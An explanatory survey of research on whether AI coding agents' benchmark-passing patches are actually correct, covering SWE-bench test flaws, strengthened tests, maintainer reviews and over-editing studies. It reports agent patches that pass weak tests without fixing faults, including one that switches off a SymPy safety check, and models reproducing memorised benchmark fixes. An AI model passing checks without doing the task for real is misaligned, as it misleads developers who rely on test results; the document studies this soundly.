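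|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 91 |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 | 97 |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 72 |
| Total | 877 | 68 | 260 |

Only 45 of the 260 patches in the last column had also failed the full tests, so PatchDiff found 215 that the developers' tests had missed.

### A patch that switches off a safety check

One of CodeStory's patches was for sympy-22714, an issue in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy normally simplifies expressions automatically, but users can turn this off. When they did, creating the point (1, 2) failed with an error saying that imaginary coordinates were not allowed.

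The complaint came from a check on the imaginary part of each coordinate. Normally the imaginary part of 1 comes out as 0, which Python treats as false. With simplification off, the result counts as true whatever the coordinate is, so the check refuses every point. In simplified form, the three versions of the check are:

```
Unpatched:   if im(c) for any coordinate c:                refuse
Developers:  if im(c) is not zero for any coordinate c:    refuse
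CodeStory:   if evaluate and im(c) for any coordinate c:   refuse
```

Here `im(c)` is the imaginary part of `c`, and `evaluate` is false when simplification is off. The developers corrected the check, while CodeStory's patch skips it whenever simplification is off. With CodeStory's patch, the point (1, 2) works and the benchmark's tests pass. But PatchDiff's test tried a point whose first coordinate is the imaginary unit, and the patched SymPy accepted it, although SymPy should refuse such a point and did before the patch.

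GenProg and its successors made the same kind of mistake when they removed libtiff's overflow check. CodeStory's patch disables a check only in some cases, by adding a condition instead of deleting a statement. This fits the prediction that wrong patches from language models would more often add code.

### Twenty-two wrong, four right and 51 uncertain

A patch can differ from the reference patch without being wrong. The researchers judged a sample of 77 of the 260 patches individually against the issue, the tests and the code.

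| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong: regression | 11 |
| Wrong: incomplete fix | 6 |
| Wrong: unrelated change in behaviour | 3 |
| Wrong: plain coding error | 2 |
| Right | 4 |
| Uncertain | 51 |

The SymPy patch is one of the regressions. One of the incomplete fixes, in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, was meant to stop a clustering function from crashing when a setting was a fraction between 0 and 1. The patch missed some of the faulty code, so certain fractions still caused an error. Half of the 22 wrong patches passed all the developers' tests.

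Most of the patches are uncertain because the issues often leave out the detail on which the two patches differ. In one issue, users of the plotting library Matplotlib could not save certain figures to a file. A reloaded figure keeps its drawing canvas with the developers' patch but not with CodeStory's. The issue doesn't mention the canvas, so readers can't tell from it which behaviour the project wanted.

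From the sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all 877 patches are wrong and that the agents' scores are about six percentage points too high. These estimates count every uncertain patch as right. Counting them all as wrong would raise the 11% to about 31%. Wu and colleagues point out that any such estimate depends on how well the 77 sampled patches represent the rest.

The researchers also classified how the agents' patches differed from the developers' patches. In 36 of the 77 cases, the two patches made the same change in different ways, and in 16 they had no change in common. In 21 cases (27.3%), the agent changed behaviour that the developers had left alone, while in only 4 it left out something that the developers had changed. Most of the additions handled extra situations, such as unusual inputs, which can make a program more robust. But 8 of the 22 wrong patches were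 wrong because of faulty additions.

All 77 patches had passed the benchmark's tests, and a patch that leaves out a necessary change is more likely to fail them than one that adds behaviour. The sample therefore over-represents patches that add behaviour, and the ratio of 21 to 4 does not show that agents make this error more often than they leave out necessary changes.

### Errors in reading the test results

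The benchmark can also misread a test run. Its software finds each test's name and result by searching the log for text patterns. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that this often goes wrong when an entry spans more than one line. In one Django task, a test's name was on one line and its description and result were on the next, so the software took the description, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name.

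Such errors affected the lists of expected results for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. If a test is missing from the list, its failure can't count against a patch. After the researchers corrected the log reader and the lists, 79 patches that had counted as solutions failed. The test scripts in GenProg's benchmark had a similar weakness.

UTBoost also adds tests. It uses GPT-4o to find where new tests belong and to write them, then runs them on both the agent's patch and the reference patch. When the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been too weak. They found 26 tasks in Verified with tests that were too weak. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed the original tests for these tasks, 92 (16%) failed the new ones.

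In one example, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn could not handle missing data. The developers' test had missing values in both columns, x and y. A patch from an IBM agent removed the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. Like patch B, it passed the test but failed in similar cases, including the ordinary one where only x has missing values.

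In total, the corrected log reader and the new tests exposed 169 wrong patches in Verified. Amazon's first-place agent lost seven solutions and fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, level with the agent that had been second. The changes are small, but the new tests covered only a few tasks.

### Tests designed to catch wrong patches

Two of UTBoost's developers, Boxi Yu and Pinjia He, later worked on *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which used a more aggressive method. *SWE-ABS* collected the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents on Verified and tried to write tests that would expose the wrong ones.

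The method has two stages. In the first, GPT-5 writes tests using the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests. It then loosens any tests that depend on incidental details of the reference patch, and adds tests for nearby code that the others don't run. In the second, GPT-5 writes new patches that pass the original tests but are meant to contain subtle mistakes. Three models vote on whether each patch is equivalent to the reference patch. GPT-5 then writes tests to reject the wrong patches and loosens any test that rejects an equivalent one.

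The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (20%), and the rejected patches came from 251 of the 500 tasks. Agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

The deliberately wrong patches contributed more than the extra coverage did. The first set of generated tests exposed at least one wrong patch on 190 tasks. Covering more of the nearby code raised this to 198, and the second stage raised it to 251. The Defects4J study by Motwani and colleagues also found that higher coverage did not lead to better patches. A test can run a faulty line without checking the result that the fault affects.

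One Django task required passing a database password to another program as an environment variable, which must be text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches didn't, but they passed the original test because its password was already text. They fail the new test, which uses a number. By the definition of a correct patch, these 25 are wrong only if a number is a valid password setting.

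The researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, and the rest to errors such as wrong data types. They assigned every patch to a category of error, so the exercise did not measure how many correct patches the new tests had rejected. Wang and colleagues allowed a verdict of "uncertain" and gave it to two thirds of their sample. The 20% figure in SWE-ABS is therefore less reliable than a count of patches that people had individually judged wrong. It also can't be compared directly with the 11% from PatchDiff, because the two studies examined different agents.

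A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. The best agent at the time solved 45.9% of tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but strengthening the tests for 150 of those tasks lowered the average score on them by 16.5 points.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Stronger tests can also be too strict. SWE-ABS reviewed the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had tests tied to the behaviour of the reference patch, despite steps meant to prevent this. The researchers corrected or removed those tests before calculating their results. Dropping the 53 tasks instead would have left 1,683 rejected patches, or 15% of the total. Nearly a quarter of the rejections come from tasks where the method at first produced unfair tests.

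The researchers call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues note that this is a share of tasks, not of patches. A single unfair test might reject one correct patch or dozens.

The benchmark's original tests have the same problem, even after the screening that produced Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

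- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One task in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has tests that import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a working patch that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for something the issue didn't ask for. A SymPy task describes one fault in a function, but the developers had fixed three at once, and the tests check all of them.
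- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are one reason for repeated failure, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of the 138 tasks is about 82, so at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks have serious flaws by the reviewers' standards.

Over-strict tests can also reward a model for having memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, in Django, requires an `edit_only` parameter that the issue doesn't specify. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around that version. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The research group Epoch AI now labels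 the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI later also withdrew its recommendation of Pro. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers reviewed each one separately. The supervised agents judged 200 tasks broken and the engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

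Some tests in Pro are too strict or enforce requirements that the task leaves out, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the investigation with agents. Both figures could be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

Since the errors partly cancel out, a benchmark score can be roughly right even when many individual verdicts are wrong. Suppose an agent passes 300 of 500 tasks, but 33 of the passing patches are wrong and 33 of the failing patches are right. The correct score is still 60%, but a developer who relied on the verdicts would accept 33 bad patches and reject 33 good ones.

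### What maintainers would accept

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of three projects in Verified whether they would accept the agents' patches.

Four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. METR did not tell the reviewers where any patch came from. It asked them not to reject a patch for lacking new tests, and it removed leftover debugging files from the agents' work, both of which helped the agents.

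The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, even though all of them had been accepted before. Reviewers differ, and a project's standards can change, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and the maintainers accept its patches on 25%, the raw gap is 35 points. Dividing 25% by 0.68 gives about 37%, which reduces the gap to about 23 points.

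Across the five models, the average gap was 34.9 points before this adjustment and 24.2 after. Even allowing for their inconsistency, the reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

- it did not solve the problem or had bugs of its own;
- it broke other code;
- its quality was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

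Maintainers can reject a correct patch because it is badly written, so their rejection rate is not an overfitting rate. The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to being rejected only for poor quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Claude models.

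METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompting might also fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the results may not hold for later models.

There is only weak evidence that the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only the models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

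METR used the 31 failed patches as a small check on over-strict tests. The patches covered 27 issues, and there was only one where the tests had rejected a patch that the maintainers considered valid. OpenAI had audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up, so its findings don't necessarily conflict with METR's. A failed patch on a task with an unfair test may also be wrong for some other reason. METR's figure comes from only 27 issues in three projects, so it is too uncertain to settle how common over-strict tests are.

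### Bugs inside Google

SWE-bench covers only open-source Python projects. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a similar agent on 178 bugs from the company's own code, in several programming languages. The agent, Passerine, used Gemini 1.5 Pro and made 20 separate attempts at each bug. The researchers then read the patches that passed the tests and judged whether any was equivalent to the developers' fix.

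| Who or what reported the bug | Bugs | At least one plausible patch | At least one patch judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Tools that detect memory and timing errors | 50 | 78% | 62% |
| A tool that detects tests that depend on their order | 50 | 68% | 24% |

For the two kinds of machine-reported bug together, the figures are 73% and 43%.

The last row has by far the largest gap. In these bugs, one test passes only if another has run before it, for example because the earlier test sets up data that the later one needs. The check on the patch ran the tests only in the order in which the tool had found the failure. A patch could make the test pass in that order while leaving it dependent on another test. Rondon and colleagues suggest trying more orders, which would take few extra resources.

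For bugs reported by people, the tests came from the developers' fix and the agent never saw them. These tests were stricter, so patches that passed them were more likely to be correct. But whether the agent could see the tests doesn't fully explain the pattern. Reports of memory and timing errors also gave the agent a way to reproduce the bug, yet about four in five of those bugs with a plausible patch had a correct one.

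The researchers had removed bugs whose tests depend on a name or text that no one could infer from the bug report, so their figures are less likely to understate what the agent could do. OpenAI later found this flaw in the pylint task. The figures are also generous, because a bug counts as fixed if any of 20 attempts was correct, and a developer would still have to find the right patch among the wrong ones.

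### Stopping a crash without fixing the fault

Security bugs often come with a proof of concept, an input or short program that triggers the fault. Many benchmarks count a vulnerability as fixed if the proof of concept no longer causes a crash. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) compared this check with a stricter one, which ran each patch against the tests the developers had added with their own fix. They collected 112 bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust.

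| Model | Crash stopped | Existing tests passed | Developers' new tests passed | Share of crash-stopping patches that fail the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Opus 4.7's patches stop the crash in nearly all of the benchmark's tasks, but about a third of those patches fail the developers' tests. The projects' existing tests hardly help to identify these patches, because nearly all patches pass them.

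A bug in PHP shows how a patch can stop a crash and still be wrong. PHP's `range()` function builds a list of values between two endpoints. It crashed on `range(9.9, [])`, where the second endpoint is an empty list, because the code wrongly treated the endpoints as text. One possible patch raises an error unless both endpoints are text. This prevents the crash and passes the existing tests, but `range()` should also accept a mixture of numbers and text, such as `range(9.9, '0')`, which the patch rejects. The developers' patch accepts the mixture, and their new test checks for it.

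A proof of concept shown to the agent acts as a visible test. With Sonnet 4.0 on the 62 Go bugs, showing it raised the number of patches that stopped the crash from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. The share of crash-stopping patches that failed those tests therefore rose from about 40% to about 49%. Ahmed and colleagues found the same pattern when agents revised patches against generated tests. The Go experiment compares single runs, so part of the change could be due to chance.

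Le and colleagues acknowledge that the developers' tests are imperfect too, since some may be incomplete or too narrow. A benchmark can also fail a correct patch because of how it applies those tests. In Fiber, a web framework written in Go, an agent fixed the fault properly and then improved an existing test to cover it. The developers had edited the same test, so when the evaluation software tried to insert their version, the two edits conflicted and the software recorded a failure without running the test. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of the cases in one full run. The researchers now restore the original test files before adding the developers' tests, but they report that SWE-bench does not handle these conflicts.

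## 2026: agent patches that change more than the fix needs

GenProg and the other early systems did damage mostly by removing code, but several studies from 2026 report that agents' patches are much larger than the developers' fixes. Researchers call changing more code than the fix needs "over-editing". An over-edited patch may still be correct, but a reviewer has to read every extra change, and the tests may not check those changes. The two most detailed studies of over-editing seem to disagree about how serious it is.

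### Bugs whose smallest fix is known

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) took 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with solutions and tests. They inserted one or two small errors into each function, such as changing `<` to `<=`, and kept only versions that failed the tests. The smallest fix is to undo the errors. This changes a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark) in half the functions, and no more than two lines in any of them.

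Let C be the faulty function, G the known fix and M the model's version. The distance d between two versions is the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version. Then

excess edit distance = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

A score of 0 means the model changed as much code as the known fix does. The body of the withdrawal function has 10 tokens, and patch C replaces one of them, so its distance is 0.1 and its excess is 0. Suppose a model makes the same change and also adds `if amount < 0: refuse`. That takes seven edits, and the new version has 16 tokens, so the distance is about 0.44 and the excess about 0.34. The measure counts the added check as excess even though the check might be useful to the bank.

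In one task, the bug was an off-by-one error with a one-line fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, which checked the inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's patch pass the same five tests. Zhu and colleagues gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

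Such extreme cases are a minority. On a larger set of bugs made in the same way, five leading models produced 8,195 passing repairs. About a third changed no more than the known fix, and 530 (6%) had an excess of at least 0.5. The researchers had a language model classify those 530, allowing more than one label for each:

- 64% added broad checks or fallbacks;
- 63% solved the task again in a different way instead of correcting the existing code;
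- 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects;
- 24% added features, such as extra plotting.

Changes to outputs are the most worrying because they can be regressions. In one case, GPT-5.5 fixed a function that logs processor use but also changed the log from one record per line to a single JSON array. The tests passed, but a program that reads the log line by line could stop working.

A high score doesn't always mean the extra edits were unnecessary. A person who checked 100 passing repairs with high scores judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were reasonable alternative fixes, and 4 were unclear.

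### The effect of instructions, reasoning, model size and training

Zhu and colleagues compared two versions of the request across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The basic version ended with "Fix and complete my function." The second added "but keep as much of the original code as possible." With the second version, the excess fell in all 50 combinations, and its average dropped from 0.195 to 0.131. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points, to 83.7%. Some of the over-editing may therefore come from how models interpret an ordinary request, and the word "complete" may have encouraged additions.

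Giving a model more time to reason had no consistent effect. With the basic request, reasoning slightly reduced the excess for most of the models compared, but GPT-5.5 added more complicated control flow when it reasoned. Larger models didn't reliably make smaller edits either. In one family of Qwen models, the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion, although larger models generally fixed more bugs.

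Training worked better, but how well depended on the method. The researchers first trained a small Qwen model to imitate minimal fixes. It repaired 93% of bugs of the kinds it had trained on but only 46% of other kinds, and its score on a general coding test fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. They then tried reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts repairs and receives a numerical reward for each. The reward was 0.1 minus the excess edit distance for a passing repair and −0.2 for a failing one. This model repaired 78% of the unfamiliar kinds of bug with an average excess of 0.050, and its general coding score held steady. When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the average excess was 0.189, nearly four times as high.

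Models can still make many unnecessary edits when told to keep changes small. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also inserted known bugs into programs and told every model to edit as little as possible. GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each passed the tests on about 76% of programs, but only about 40% of the GPT model's edits were necessary, compared with 72% of Claude's. Letting models run the tests and try again raised their pass rates without making their edits more precise. The benchmark leaves out programs that most of the models had repaired perfectly, so these figures are for harder cases.

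### Patch size in whole projects

In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) compared patches from 28 repair systems in the SWE-bench Verified rankings with the developers' own patches for the same real issues. For each task a system solved, they divided the number of lines it changed by the number the developers changed. On average, all 28 systems changed more lines than the developers, and the median system changed 122% more.

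That average gives a lot of weight to tasks with tiny fixes. If an agent changes 10 lines in each of two tasks and the developers changed 1 and 19, the totals are equal, but the average ratio is more than 5. Some systems also left many tests and scripts in their patches. The four systems that left them in the largest share of their solved tasks also had the largest patches, at over 11 times the developers' size. But half of the systems left them in at most seven solved tasks, so these files don't explain the median.

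Among the 28 systems, those that told their model to make small changes produced patches about as large as those from systems that didn't. This doesn't contradict the effect that Zhu and colleagues found. They changed only one clause of the request, while the 28 systems differed in many ways, so the Zhu result is better evidence of what the instruction itself does.

### Undoing one block at a time

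Patch size doesn't show whether the extra code was necessary. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, checked this for 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, 6,728 of them on SWE-bench Verified. The others were on DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in five programming languages. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the finished patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. A new file counts as one block.
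2. Undo one block, leave the others in place, and run the task's tests.
3. If a test fails, count the block as needed. If they all pass, count it as unneeded.
4. Restore the block and repeat with the next one.

The *code necessity* of a patch is the share of its code blocks that are needed. The method doesn't grade changes to tests, because SWE-bench resets the test files before it evaluates a patch.

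On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. That figure includes the agents' tests but not the developers' tests, which the benchmark stores separately from their fix. Excluding test files, the ratio was 1.09, and for code alone it was 0.86. Goel and colleagues counted all changes to tests and every unneeded block as extra edits. Of these edits, 61% were to tests, 21% to code, 13% to documentation, and the rest to comments or formatting.

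The agents' code was about as necessary as the developers' code, with average scores of 0.887 for the agents and 0.864 for the developers. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers, and three Gemini Flash models left more. On DeepSWE, the agents averaged 0.797 and the developers 0.785, but 58% of the extra edits were code. Most DeepSWE tasks are requests for new features, so their patches have many more blocks.

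A score of 0.887 means about 11% of the code blocks in an average patch were unneeded. A patch with only one code block scores 1 automatically, because undoing that block restores the original bug. The unneeded share is higher when the blocks from all patches are counted together, at about 26% for the agents and 33% for the developers.

Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code as part of the fix, and hardly any was left over from debugging. The amount varied between models that solved similar numbers of tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81% of the tasks, but Claude Sonnet 5 left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini 3.7 Flash left 1.23.

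### Why the comparison with developers reverses

A block can do something useful that no test checks. To look for such blocks, Goel and colleagues had a language model write short scripts that call the changed code. They ran each script on the agent's full patch, on the patch without the block, and on the developers' version. Of the 3,559 unneeded blocks they could check, 89% changed the program's behaviour. Most of the others were duplicate checks or guards with no effect.

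The researchers then used a stronger definition of need. A block also counted as needed if the developers' version behaved like the patch with the block rather than the patch without it. Suppose an agent adds a block to patch C that refuses negative amounts. The two original tests pass without this block, so it counts as unneeded at first. A script then runs `withdraw(100, -20)`. The block becomes needed if the developers' version also refuses the amount, but stays unneeded if that version returns 120.

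| What counts as needed | Agents | Developers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests fail without the block | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 |
| Tests fail, or the block matches the developers' behaviour | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 |
| Tests fail, or the block changes any behaviour | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 |

The stronger check reclassified 84% of the developers' unneeded blocks but only 35% of the agents'. This is partly automatic for the developers, since any behaviour they add matches their own version. The −4.5 therefore shows that agents more often add behaviour the developers didn't choose, not that agents write more useless code. For 45% of the agents' unneeded blocks, the developers' version behaved like the patch without the block.

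The fairest comparison depends on whether the developers' choices define what the task needed. Those choices are a reasonable guide to the project's goals, but the developers may not have thought of a useful check.

### How both studies can be right

Zhu and colleagues studied functions that were right except for one or two small errors, so almost any extra edit was unnecessary. They measured how far each patch was from the known minimal fix. Goel and colleagues studied real issues, where the fix may need new code and several designs can work. They checked whether the tests still passed with a block of code removed.

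The second measure can miss the kind of over-editing found in the first. If a one-line fix sits in the middle of 60 new lines, the measure treats them all as one block. Undoing that block brings the bug back, so all 60 lines count as needed, and the patch can score 1 despite containing a lot of surplus code. This flaw can't be the main reason for the good scores, because the agents changed fewer lines of code overall than the developers did.

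The two studies also used different models, and only Goel and colleagues compared them with people. In the other study, no programmers repaired the 400 faulty functions, so it doesn't show whether people would have made smaller changes.

Together, the studies show that the typical excess in a passing agent patch is something added, which in whole projects is often a test. Neither study counted deletions separately, so they don't show that agents have stopped deleting features. An unneeded addition may be harmless or even useful, whereas GenProg's deletions were nearly always wrong.

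### When extra code is welcome

If tests are used to measure which code is needed, untested code counts as unneeded, however important it is. If an agent had written the original withdrawal function, the overdraft check would count as unneeded, because both tests pass without it. So would libtiff's overflow check, even though removing it made the program vulnerable again. Undoing one block at a time can also mislead when two blocks do the same job, because the tests pass when either one is undone but may fail when both are.

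Extra code is most clearly welcome when it protects behaviour that people want but haven't tested. It is less welcome when it changes an output that other programs use, or when the person asked for a small fix. Tests and patch size can't distinguish these cases. Goel and colleagues planned to ask people which blocks they would remove, but left that for later work.

Extra code might also make a project harder to maintain. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents three tasks in a row on the same project. On the later tasks, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer when they started from their own earlier changes than when they started from the developers' changes. But the disadvantage disappeared when the earlier changes still passed all of their tests and hadn't already solved the next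 task. In these short sequences, broken behaviour was a bigger problem for later agents than untidy or surplus code. The study didn't measure how hard the code was for people to maintain.

### The tests that agents add

Goel and colleagues checked the agents' added tests by putting 1,962 small artificial bugs into the patched code. The agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's own tests. About 5% of the bugs were caught by the agents' tests but not by the benchmark's. Many of the added tests are therefore useful, even though the size comparisons count them as excess.

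*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compared whole test suites written by coding agents and by humans. In one group of projects, the suites by Claude, Cursor and Codex caught 84% to 86% of artificial bugs, while the human suites caught 67%. Claude wrote an average of 152 tests and the humans 37, so a reviewer would have had much more to read.

A test can catch artificial bugs and still require the wrong behaviour, because it detects changes to the code without showing that the original code was right. In about half of the patches with added tests, the agent wrote all of the tests after finishing the fix. Only 9% of these patches had a recorded run in which a test failed before the fix and passed afterwards. As Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, tests are no longer independent evidence when the same AI system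 writes both the tests and the code. The reviewer then has to check whether the tests match the request.

Agents also rely heavily on mocks, which are simple stand-ins for other parts of a program. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents added mocks in 36% of their commits (saved sets of changes) that touched tests, compared with 26% of other commits. A test with a mock can pass even if the real component behaves differently.

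### Removing the surplus afterwards

Goel and colleagues also tried two ways to remove unneeded code from finished patches without the benchmark's tests, which an agent wouldn't have in normal use. In pruning, a program undoes each block in turn and leaves it out if the available tests still pass. In self-audit, a model must justify each change in its patch and drop any it can't. The table uses the stronger definition of need.

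| Method | Unneeded code blocks removed | Share of removed blocks that were unneeded | Retested patches that still solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 66.5% | 39.6% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's and the project's tests | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |
| Self-audit | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |

Self-audit missed most of the unneeded code but rarely broke a patch. Pruning found more, but over half of the blocks it removed were needed. It also worked on only 2,495 patches, because the others had no usable test command or gave unreliable results.

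The 89.1% figure overstates how safe pruning is. Pruning never removes a patch's last code block, so it couldn't change the code in the 1,468 patches that had only one. Almost all the failures must therefore come from the other 1,027 patches, so pruning broke about a quarter of the patches it could have shortened.

A third method is to have another model rewrite the patch. Luo and colleagues trained a small model to do this as part of a tool called RECAP. Across four repair systems, it cut patches from an average of 242% larger than the developers' to 4% larger. It broke 93 of the 1,300 patches that had solved their tasks but made 121 failing patches pass. The rewrite also gave a second model a chance to solve the task, so the new successes don't prove that surplus code had caused the failures. When the researchers instead asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten the patches, each system lost between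 29 and 44 solved tasks.

RECAP's best results came from keeping a rewrite only if it passed the benchmark's tests. That added 23 to 42 solved tasks per system, but the patches were selected and scored with the same tests.

Pruning has the same weakness as Kali, the system that could only delete code. Both remove code when the tests pass without it. Most of the needed blocks that pruning removed did something that neither the project's tests nor the agent's tests exercised.
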